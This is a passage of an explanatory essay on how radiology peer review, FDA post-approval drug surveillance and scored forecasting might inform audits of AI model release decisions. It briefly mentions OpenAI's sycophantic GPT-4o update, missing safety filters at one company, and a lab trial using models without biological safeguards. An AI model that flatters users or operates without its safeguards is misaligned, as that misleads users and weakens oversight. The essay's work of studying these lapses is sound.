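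Hindsight was another reason. David Larson said in Digital Health's *Peer review to improve care* that knowing the answer "creates a false sense of certainty". At Cincinnati Children's Hospital, reviewers get cases with identifying information removed and ask what might have made them miss the same thing. The hospital dropped scoring and performance tracking after two years.

*Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* compares one department's old and new programmes. The number of radiologists taking part each month rose from 5 to 35, monthly submissions from 3 to 36, and improvement projects from 5 to 61. People became much more willing to report, but the figures don't show that they read scans more accurately afterwards. The two programmes also counted different things, since a "learning opportunity" is a broader category than a discrepancy.

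The argument for scoring is that a department needs a way to find out which radiologists read scans badly and whether errors are becoming rarer. Peer learning can't provide that, because radiologists choose which cases to submit. A rise from 3 to 36 cases could mean that they made more errors or that they were more willing to report them. In the Canadian trial, 88% of the radiologists under review thought the review worthwhile and 79% thought their scores appropriate, though one of the study's authors worked for the company that made the software. A committee that looked at the most serious cases agreed that all of them were errors.

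Scoring has been a poor way to find weak radiologists. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* calls it "exceedingly rare" for scoring to identify one. There may be few to find, but if reviewers skip the worst cases and score the rest leniently, even a bad radiologist will have a good record.

Radiologists now largely favor peer learning over scoring. Sharpe (2023), in *Building a Culture of Quality Improvement*, reports that more than half of the respondents to a national survey already used peer learning, and that the major accrediting boards accept it as equivalent to scoring. Sharpe belongs to the committee that promotes peer learning and ran the survey. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' draft *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026) calls for at least six blame-free meetings a year,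 separate from governance and without recordings. But scoring hasn't disappeared. In 2026 the American College of Radiology announced on its *RADPEER* page a replacement, RADPEER QI, that combines peer review with peer learning.

The evidence against RADPEER is mostly about colleagues grading each other without knowing what was actually wrong with the patient. It is much weaker evidence against scoring readers against a later diagnosis. English breast screening uses the same interval cancers to calculate an error rate and to teach readers. The rate doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to criticise a colleague, though the class a reviewer gives each case does to some extent. A reviewer who calls a case "unsatisfactory" creates a formal incident for the service, and could avoid that by choosing "learning points".

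### What AI approvals lack

The screening audit works because readers make the same kind of decision many thousands of times. In the service that Cox and Powell studied, more than 93,000 screens yielded 52 possible errors. An AI company makes far fewer approvals, for models that differ in their abilities, safeguards and users. The number of decisions needed for a useful score has to be calculated separately.

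Screening also has a fixed interval, and the mammogram stays the same throughout it. A company may replace a model within months, or change its safeguards and system prompt while people are using it. By the end of a one-year forecast, people may no longer be using the model that the approver made the forecast about.

The cancer registry is the hardest part of radiology's re-review for AI companies to copy. Most cancers that matter are eventually diagnosed, and the registry records them independently of the screening service. AI incident databases depend on somebody noticing a harm, connecting it to a model and reporting it. A person who got a model's help with a biological weapon would try to prevent all three. Companies can search their own logs, but Anthropic had none for the feedback platforms where its filters were off.

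An AI company that has kept an old model can run new tests on it. This gives it an advantage over radiologists, who can't take a better mammogram of a patient as she was three years ago.

Companies could also copy radiology's blinded reading by giving reviewers old approval files without the outcomes, some for models that later caused trouble and some for models that didn't. This would be difficult for famous cases, since people in the industry would recognise the April 2025 update to GPT-4o even with its name removed.

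This kind of re-reading would be easier for small decisions that staff make in large numbers, such as whether a flagged conversation shows misuse. Anthropic could mix the 62 conversations in which its staff found no clear misuse with known red-teaming attempts, remove the labels and give the set to new readers.

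## What happens to drugs after regulators approve them

Drug regulators have more in common with AI approvers than radiologists do. Drug regulators judge a fairly small number of new and different products, which people then use in ways nobody tested. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 222 new drugs between 2001 and 2010, about 22 a year, and researchers have followed all of them to see which had safety problems. For some years, US law also required the FDA to re-review new drugs on a fixed schedule, until Congress dropped the rule.

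### What trials leave unknown

Before the FDA decides on a drug, the company typically tests it in thousands of patients over five to ten years, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020). Fortune (2017) reports that most individual FDA approval trials have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

Suppose a drug kills one patient in every 1,000, and 1,000 patients take it in trials. The chance that it kills none of them is about 37% (0.999^1,000). If one patient does die, the doctors may well blame the illness. A trial of 1,000 patients without a death rules out, with 95% confidence, only death rates above about 3 in 1,000, and a drug with that death rate would kill 3,000 people if a million later took it. A harm that takes two years to develop won't show up in a six-month trial of any size.

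Doctors also give drugs to people unlike those in the trials. The FDA approved cisapride for night-time acid reflux in adults, but many paediatricians prescribed it to infants with reflux, and 24 of those infants reportedly died (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002, *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*).

Regulators learn about such harms partly from manufacturers, which must submit safety reports, and partly from doctors and patients, who report voluntarily. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of harmful reactions reach the FDA's voluntary system. The agency warns in its *Drug and Biologics Safety Surveillance Best Practice Statement* that the number of reports doesn't reliably show how often a harm occurs, because nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug, most cases go unreported, and news coverage prompts extra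 reports.

Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs* reports that drugs tested on fewer people generally didn't have more trouble later, which is evidence against small trials being the main problem. One possible reason for this finding is that regulators accept small trials mostly for rare diseases. Few people take those drugs, so rare harms may stay hidden after approval too.

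### How often problems come to light

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known count of safety events after approval. It followed 222 approvals until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and safety communications, in which the FDA tells the public about a newly found risk.

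The study found 123 safety events after approval: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Of the drugs studied, 71 (32%) had at least one event. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, and only a quarter of first events came within two and a half years.

Downing and colleagues then asked whether anything known at approval was associated with later safety events. In the table, a rate ratio of 2 means events were twice as frequent as in the comparison group, after adjustment for the other characteristics.

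| Known at approval | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a psychiatric illness | 3.78 | 1.77–8.06 |
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15–4.21 |
| Biologic (made from living cells or organisms) | 1.93 | 1.06–3.52 |
| Approved close to the review deadline | 1.90 | 1.19–3.05 |
| Review took less than 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24–0.87 |

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumour, provided the company later confirms the benefit. The intervals in the table are wide, so the true increase for approvals near a deadline could be as small as 19% or as large as threefold.

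An older study by Lasser and colleagues found a much lower rate. Of 548 drugs approved from 1975 to 1999, 56 (10.2%) had acquired a new boxed warning or been withdrawn for safety reasons by 2000. The study didn't count safety communications, which make up almost half of Downing's events. The 10.2% also understates the eventual rate, because many of the drugs had been approved too recently for their safety problems to emerge. When Lasser and colleagues adjusted for this, they estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of a boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years.

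Lasser's group later extended the work to 748 drugs approved up to 2009. The Hospitalist reports that 15.2% received a boxed warning and 4.3% left the market for safety reasons, at least one of them as late as 30 years after approval. Half of the boxed warnings came after the drug had been on sale for 12 years.

Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues published the newest count in February 2026, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*. It covers 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. They looked for the same kinds of event as Downing and colleagues, but found them for only 23.2% of the drugs. Their median follow-up was slightly longer, at 12.1 years, so too little follow-up can't be the main reason for the lower figure. The main reason might be a change in the kinds of drugs approved, since among the more recent approvals, drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as others to reach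 a first safety action.

### Why 32% is not the share of wrong approvals

Of Downing's 123 events, 120 left the drug on sale. A boxed warning often tells doctors how to use a drug more safely, and a drug that needs one can still do far more good than harm. For example, suddenly stopping some beta-blockers, a group of heart drugs, can make heart disease worse. Timolol got a boxed warning about this in 1983, metoprolol in 1985 and atenolol in 1987. Few people would say the FDA should have refused to approve these drugs.

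The beta-blockers also show that a drug gets a warning only if somebody decides to write one. Lasser and colleagues found three related drugs that still had no such warning in 2000. If each boxed warning counts as an approver's error, the approvers of atenolol made an error and the approvers of those three drugs did not, although the danger may have been the same for all six.

Three of the 222 drugs in Downing's study, or 1.4%, were withdrawn. That is about one twenty-fourth of the headline figure. The three were Bextra, for arthritis; Zelnorm, for irritable bowel syndrome; and Raptiva, for psoriasis. Drug Discovery & Development reports that Bextra and Zelnorm posed risks to the heart and blood vessels, and that Raptiva raised the risk of a rare, fatal brain infection.

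| Drugs studied | Broad measure of a problem | Share with a problem | Share withdrawn for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 548 approved 1975–1999 (Lasser and colleagues) | Boxed warning or withdrawal | 10.2% | 2.9% |
| 222 approved 2001–2010 (Downing and colleagues) | Boxed warning, safety communication or withdrawal | 32.0% | 1.4% |
| 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval 2011–2020 | As above, plus ordinary warnings on the label | 69.2% | 3.8% |

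The last row comes from *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. It shows a much higher rate of problems for cancer drugs than Downing's study, where cancer and blood drugs had the fewest problems of any field, at 21.4% compared with 60% for psychiatric drugs, according to Fricker. Most of the gap exists because the last row includes ordinary label warnings, which Downing's study didn't count. These warnings affected 33 of the 52 cancer drugs. Without them, at most 12 drugs (23%) had an event of the kind Downing counted, which is close to 21.4%.

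The FDA's later decisions also suggest that it did not see these warnings as a sign of bad approvals. Nine of the 36 cancer drugs with a safety action went on to receive accelerated approval for further uses.

Withdrawals are also a poor measure. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* points out that they are rare and that factors other than a drug's safety can influence them. Only three of 222 drugs were withdrawn, so one more would raise the rate by a third. Regulators may also leave a drug on the market that they would never have approved had they known its risks, because patients already depend on it and a warning is less disruptive than a ban. A count of withdrawals would miss such approvals.

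It would be better to ask whether the approvers, knowing what is known now, would still approve the drug for the same patients. That requires an estimate of the drug's benefits as well as its harms, which none of these counts includes. The answer could be no even for a drug with no new warnings, if it turns out not to work.

Even a drug that fails this test may have been sensible to approve at the time, because no realistic trial could have detected some harms. Other harms had already appeared before approval. Lasser and colleagues mention alosetron, a bowel drug that the FDA approved in February 2000 even though trials had linked it to ischaemic colitis, in which the bowel loses part of its blood supply. It left the market that November because of the same condition. The FDA also approved the antibiotic grepafloxacin despite reports of disturbed heart rhythm and two possible deaths, and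 that drug later left the market as well.

Approvals like these are the natural place to look for errors of judgment, since the approvers had the relevant facts and decided that the risk was acceptable. But these two drew attention only because the drugs failed. Other drugs may have shown equally worrying signs in their trials and caused no trouble afterwards. Without the files on those drugs, nobody can tell whether the approvers gave such signs too little weight or were unlucky twice. OpenAI's review of its sycophantic model also lacked comparable cases that had turned out well.

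### Approvals close to a deadline

The counts can help identify when approvals are more likely to go wrong, though they are weak evidence about whether any particular approval was wrong. The best evidence of this kind is about deadlines.

Under a 1992 law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the FDA sets a target date for deciding each drug application. Reviewers have ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority one (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*). Congress has renewed the programme several times, most recently through fiscal year 2027.

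In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that FDA approvals bunched up just before these deadlines, and that the drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems later. Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple disputed how robust the finding was that same year, as did Schick and colleagues in 2017. Downing's study, by a different team using a different measure of safety, also found a higher rate of safety problems among drugs approved near the deadline. This makes the original result less likely to be a fluke, but it doesn't settle the cause.

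One explanation is that reviewers who are short of time may miss a danger, or approve a drug at too high a dose or without a warning it needs. The other is that the drugs differ. Reviewers can finish an easy application early, while a doubtful one is more likely to be still under review as the deadline approaches, so drugs approved near the deadline would have more problems even if nobody had hurried.

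The figures on review time fit the second explanation quite well. Drugs that the FDA approved in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety events. Marfa Public Radio (2017) reports that Downing's team speculated that some applications contain clearer evidence of safety. Doernberg and colleagues found that recent drugs whose review took more than 400 days reached their first safety action sooner, in about a sixth of the time.

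The length of a review may therefore work as a crude forecast, even though nobody recorded it as one. The FDA's decision to require a safety study after approval may be another. In the same study, drugs with this requirement had their first safety action in about a third of the time it took for other drugs. This suggests that reviewers could tell riskier drugs from safer ones to some extent, though closer study of these drugs may also have uncovered more problems.

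Cohen and colleagues tried to separate haste from difficulty by looking at dates unrelated to the drugs. They collected approvals from the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea going back to 1980. December accounted for 18.64% of them, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries, but did not rise before either holiday where people don't celebrate it.

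Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers like to finish pending work before a break. No law sets a quota for December, and the FDA's own reporting year ends in September. The agencies approved especially many drugs in December when they had approved few earlier in the year, and the drugs approved in those Decembers had even more reported harms than other December approvals. Overall, end-of-year approvals had about twice as many reported harms, according to Becker.

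Cohen and colleagues checked whether difficult drugs pile up in December and found that December drugs were no more novel than others and hadn't spent longer under review. They also found no sign that companies timed their applications to get a lenient December reviewer. The study's weak point is its measure of harm, which consists of reports that manufacturers, doctors and patients send in. Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them. For the United States, the researchers partly adjusted for how widely people used each drug.

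They estimate that rushed reviews lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope figure. They also concede that rushing could do more good than harm overall. If regulators are usually too cautious, a rushed approval may bring sick people a useful drug sooner, and the data don't include those benefits. But they point out that even an overly cautious agency has no reason to relax its standards only in December.

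This kind of study is less prone to hindsight bias than a case review, because nobody has to reopen a file already knowing the outcome. It can also use a rougher definition of error. A boxed warning is weak evidence that an approval was wrong, but if it is equally weak for drugs approved in December and in May, a difference in warning rates between the two groups is still informative. However, the result applies only to a way of working, so it can't show which reviewer was careless or which December drug should have been approved later.

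An AI company could easily collect equivalent data by recording each approval's planned launch date and the date testers finished. This would help it check whether deadlines affect approvals, which matters given the reported pressure at OpenAI to finish tests in time for releases. But the company would probably have far fewer approvals to study than the thousands Cohen and colleagues had.

They suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or using a "holding tank" in which some drugs approved in a busy period get a second review before the final go-ahead. If the second reviewers reversed approvals more often for December drugs than for a comparison group from quieter months, haste would be the likelier explanation.

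### The review at 18 months

In 2007 Congress required the FDA to review the reports of harm for each new drug 18 months after approval or after 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. According to FDA's *Postmarket Drug and Biologic Safety Evaluations*, staff looked for serious harms that nobody had identified during development and known side effects that were appearing unusually often. The agency posted summaries online.

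*Assessment of the impact of scheduled postmarketing safety summary analyses* (Sekine, Pinnow and colleagues, 2016) evaluated this scheduled re-review, which took place under a national law. It examined 458 newly approved products, 300 of which had gone through a scheduled review. The reviews found a new danger that led to a label change for 11 of the 300 (3.7%). Over the same period, the FDA made 713 safety-related label changes, and fewer than 2% of them came from the scheduled reviews. Sekine and colleagues concluded that the reviews added only marginal value to the FDA's other monitoring.

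Congress ended the requirement in December 2016. In its best practice statement, the FDA calls the reviews largely redundant and an inefficient use of staff. It adds that many drugs for rare diseases never reached 10,000 users, so their reviews never came due. The agency now decides how closely to watch each drug based on the drug's risks. For example, it watches more closely those drugs that work in a new way, have a narrow margin between a useful and a dangerous dose, or received accelerated approval.

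This is the most direct evidence against scheduled re-review in any of the fields considered so far. The FDA had an interest in getting rid of the work, but the figures are clear enough to take seriously. Two features of the reviews help explain the result.

The reviewers mostly looked at reports that their colleagues were already monitoring, so there was little left to find. Filters were missing from a part of Anthropic's operations that nobody had been monitoring. A fixed review date is likely to be more useful when it makes people collect new evidence, by running a new test or checking a safeguard that everyone assumes is working.

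A review at 18 months would also have come before most of the first safety events in Downing's study, three-quarters of which occurred more than two and a half years after approval. Safety problems seem to surface faster now. Among drugs with a safety action in their first five years, Doernberg and colleagues found that the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years before the 2007 law to 1.8 years after it. But they found no significant change in the time to a first action across all drugs after adjusting for differences between them. Anyone who sets dates for re-review, including lawmakers who want AI developers to keep their risk assessments up to date, would need some idea of how long harms take to appear.

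The FDA was also not trying to measure anyone's accuracy. The 289 reviews that led to no label change were mostly wasted effort for finding new dangers, but they are needed to work out how often approvals go wrong, because they make up most of the denominator.

### Periodic reports and renewals elsewhere

Companies send European regulators periodic safety update reports on a fixed schedule. By default, these are due every six months for a drug's first two years on sale, every year for the next two and every three years after that. European approvals have also traditionally lapsed after five years unless regulators weighed the benefits and risks again and renewed them. A renewed approval usually had no end date.

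The renewal has the right scope, since it covers benefits as well as harms and requires a decision on every drug, including those that have caused no trouble. The periodic reports are closer to the FDA's old reviews. *The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports*, a study of biological drugs, found that regulators changed the official product information significantly more often after reports on cancer and immune-system drugs than after reports on other kinds. Doctors have used hormones such as insulin for decades, so new findings about them are rare. The study recommends basing the reporting requirements on risk, an approach the FDA also eventually adopted.

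South Korea has required companies to study new drugs in ordinary use after approval. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 of these studies. In the 22 that measured effectiveness, the drugs worked about as well as earlier trials had indicated, and the safety results mostly matched what was already known. But the studies had no comparison groups, so they were badly suited to detecting a modest increase in a common illness, such as a few extra heart attacks among older patients.

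### Confirmatory trials, and whether companies finish them

Accelerated approval comes closest to a forecast with a built-in test. The regulator predicts from an early sign that a drug will help patients, and the company must run a trial to test that prediction and report its progress about every 180 days.

Of the 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020, 33 have since converted to ordinary approval, 11 have left the market and eight are unresolved. If every drug that left the market counts as a wrong prediction, the error rate is 21%, and it would rise to 37% if the eight unresolved drugs also failed. Neither figure is exact, since a company can stop selling a drug for commercial reasons, but both are a better measure of wrong predictions than the count of warnings. Safety actions were more common among the drugs that converted to ordinary approval (79%) than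 among those that left the market (55%), although with so few drugs the difference could be chance.

Such a test is useful only if companies carry it out. In April 2026, Eglovitch summarised the FDA's figures on all the studies it requires after approval, for the year to September 2024, in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*. Of the studies still open, 70% were on schedule.

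FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* counts a study that hasn't started as on schedule if its planned start date hasn't passed. Of the 252 studies required in fiscal 2024, 87% fell into this category. Older studies are more informative. Of the 316 that the FDA required in fiscal 2018, companies had completed 35% about six years later, and 24% were running late. Companies also failed to send 101 of the 750 annual progress reports due in fiscal 2024.

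RAPS, a professional body for people who work in drug regulation, describes a study with more favourable results. It covered 88 post-approval trials for drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. Companies had completed 86% of the trials by the end of 2023. They had published 94% of the completed effectiveness trials but only 75% of the completed safety trials, so someone checking past approvals from published results would miss a quarter of the completed safety trials.

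The FDA can also close old studies without getting an answer. The FDA report *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* covers 1,636 studies that were open when the 2007 law passed. By the end of 2024, 98% were closed. But of the 1,553 studies that the FDA's main drug centre was responsible for, 406 closed because the agency released the company from its obligation. It does this when a study is no longer feasible or useful, or when the company has formally withdrawn the drug's application. Each release may have had a good reason, but about a quarter of the centre's studies closed without answering the original question.

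The FDA can also extend the due date for a required study in children. It then treats the new date as the original one, so a study that was about to be late counts as on schedule. An auditor who wanted to know how late the results really were would need the due date the FDA set at approval.

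## Forecasters who are scored: weather, intelligence and AI

FDA reviewers don't publish the chance that a new drug will later need a warning, so researchers judge the reviewers' accuracy from what happened to the drugs. Weather forecasters have published probabilities for decades, and they learn within a day or so whether it rained. Intelligence analysts often wait months to learn whether they were right. People who forecast the dangers of AI may wait many years, and some of their questions may never get a clear answer.

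### Rain forecasts

The US National Weather Service has included a probability of rain in its public forecasts since 1965, although some forecasters and members of the public resisted this at first. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes three experiments with probabilities at four of the service's offices. In one, forecasters gave a temperature range and the probability that the temperature would fall within it. *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* explains that the service normally gave the public temperatures without probabilities.

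In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from routine forecasts and experiments that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities. In weather forecasting, "reliable" means well calibrated.

Daily feedback is a plausible reason weather forecasters are well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 60 days in a year. It should rain on about 18 of them. If it rains on 30, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since a well-calibrated forecaster would see that many rainy days less than one year in a thousand. A forecaster who keeps a tally will know to give a higher probability on similar days.

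A weather forecast has no effect on the rain, but doctors try to cure the patients whose chances they estimate. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, point out that patients who recover are unlikely to question what the doctor predicted. Like doctors, AI approvers try to prevent the harm they predict. When they think a model is dangerous, they usually add safeguards or delay its release.

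Weather forecasters also have good statistical forecasts to start from, so feedback may not fully explain why they are well calibrated. But Mandel and Barnes count bridge players among the well-calibrated experts too, and bridge players get quick feedback but have no statistical forecasts to help them.

### Canadian intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have mostly expressed uncertainty in words. *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts how American officers judged that a planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance", and Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good. The general who wrote the report said afterwards that he had expected people to read the phrase as "not too good".

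Without scores, an agency also struggles to show that it has improved. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call the usual pattern "accountability ping-pong". Critics blame an agency for missing a threat, the agency becomes quicker to issue warnings, and critics then blame it for false alarms. Only a record of accuracy would show whether the agency had got better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

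One division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit kept the numbers needed for such a record. Its 15 analysts, who covered the Middle East and Africa, put a number next to each forecast in their internal drafts, using nine points on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, they wrote that two countries were "very unlikely [1/10]" to launch an offensive war within six months. A manager reviewed the numbers, but the finished reports did not include them.

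The analysts therefore turned their own words into probabilities when they wrote their forecasts. They gave no number to forecasts that used "could" or "might", because they considered those words too imprecise. Mandel and Barnes collected 3,881 judgments from March 2005 to December 2011. Of these, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those had numbers. Two experts from outside the division then decided whether each event had happened, and could give a clear answer for about 80% of the forecasts. After a few further exclusions, 1,514 remained.

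The analysts discriminated very well. They put 94% of these forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Their Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The uncertainty term is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate. The analysts removed about three-quarters of it by giving higher probabilities to the events that happened. The last term corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

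Most of that gap came from underconfidence. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to several sceptical audiences.

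The unit didn't give analysts systematic feedback on their accuracy. They still learned to tell likely events from unlikely ones, probably through expertise and criticism from colleagues. But nobody seems to have noticed that the analysts were underconfident in their probabilities, which a yearly tally of forecasts against outcomes would have shown.

Mandel and Barnes worked out a correction that moved each forecast further from 50%. It reduced the typical gap from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6 when they kept to the unit's own scale.

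| Analyst's probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% |

This correction would be dangerous for rare disasters, since it changes a 10% chance to zero. It may also work less well on new forecasts, because Mandel and Barnes chose it using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, and they warn against applying it elsewhere. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes a stricter test on prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities. Markets on whether people will achieve their own goals tend to be too optimistic. A correction fitted to markets that had closed before 2025 improved the Brier score on later ones by only 1.5%.

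The Canadian result has some weaknesses, since analysts partly chose what to forecast and the study left out the vaguest cases. Mandel and Barnes added the ambiguous outcomes back in with partial scores, which worsened the Brier score only to 0.090. When they instead treated forecasts without numbers as 50%, the score was 0.097.

*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* also tested the method that an outsider would need for most existing reports, which give likelihoods only in words. The researchers took 3,622 forecasts and were able to translate phrases such as "likely" into numbers afterwards for 2,013 of them. Calibration and discrimination were again very good. The analysts were again underconfident, and they did as well on their most prominent judgments as on the rest, which is some evidence that easy questions don't explain the results.

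Translating words into probabilities afterwards can work if the writers use the words consistently. It would have failed for "a fair chance", because the general and the president gave the phrase opposite meanings. The Canadian scale also had nothing between 0 and 10%, so an approver couldn't have used it to distinguish a 2% risk from a 0.2% risk.

### Training, teams and stable skill

The Good Judgment Project, run from the University of Pennsylvania, won a US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament by a wide margin. In its first two years, 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015). Differences in accuracy between participants were surprisingly stable over time.

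That stability matters for anyone who wants to score approvers. The top scorers mostly didn't fall back to the average in the next round, which they would have done if their scores were luck. Researchers now call people with an unusually accurate record superforecasters.

Open-mindedness, political knowledge and cognitive ability were associated with better forecasts. Training in probabilistic reasoning also helped, as did working in teams that shared information and debated their reasoning. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* puts the advantage of teams at about 10%. The participants were more intelligent and better informed than the general public, so these effects may be larger or smaller in other groups.

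### AI forecasts from 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 superforecasters and experts. It included 172 questions, some of which run to the end of the century, and 38 had answers by September 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that participants had given to what happened in AI.

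| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on every line. Multiplying the figures in each column would favour them by about 65 to 1, but that assumes the four results are independent, and faster-than-expected progress in AI as a whole would make all four more likely. Each result alone favours the experts by only between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

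Across all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Experts also expected faster progress in green technology than superforecasters did, and there the experts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be correct for AI.

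Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A complacent AI approver who always predicted no harm would score well for the same reason.

The olympiad result also needs some care, because a question about when something will happen can be answered early only if the event happens early. Anyone who scores such questions before they have all closed will therefore count the surprisingly early events but miss non-events that are settled later. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates this with 2,018 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 1.7% of them had closing dates after the researchers collected the data, but including them visibly changed the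 calibration curve.

### More recent checks

Since 2025, the institute has surveyed a panel of AI experts roughly every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The median expert had correctly rated this more likely than not, but the solution came 14 years before the forecast's deadline.

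The panel's forecasts about METR's time-horizon test are also looking low. The test measures the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The question stays open until the end of December, but later models can only raise the record.

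Short-range forecasts of test scores can be quite good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. But the same people expected the score on a test of hacking ability to reach 62%, and it reached 82%. They also expected three AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

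The survey also included questions on whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. Answering these is closer than most forecasting to predicting an approver's risk judgment.

| OpenAI risk category | Rise in question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Rose |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Rose |
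| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Rose |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

On the three questions whose answers are now known, the median forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. Three related questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. Still, three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that highly advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, so they were not complacent about the risks.

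### Biological risk: a test score and a laboratory trial

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study for the institute, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work.

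The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) pointed out that most of the experts didn't expect AI to match such a team before 2030, but that it had already done so in early 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

Experts who stood by their conditional estimate should therefore have raised their risk forecast to about 1.5%. Nobody can check that number soon, because a year without such an epidemic favours 0.3% over 1.5% by only about 1.01 to 1.

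A laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site offered a quicker check on part of the argument. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to use AI models as well, including some models without their biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

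| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters first underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test, then overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Raising their later forecasts to correct for the first error would have made the second one larger.

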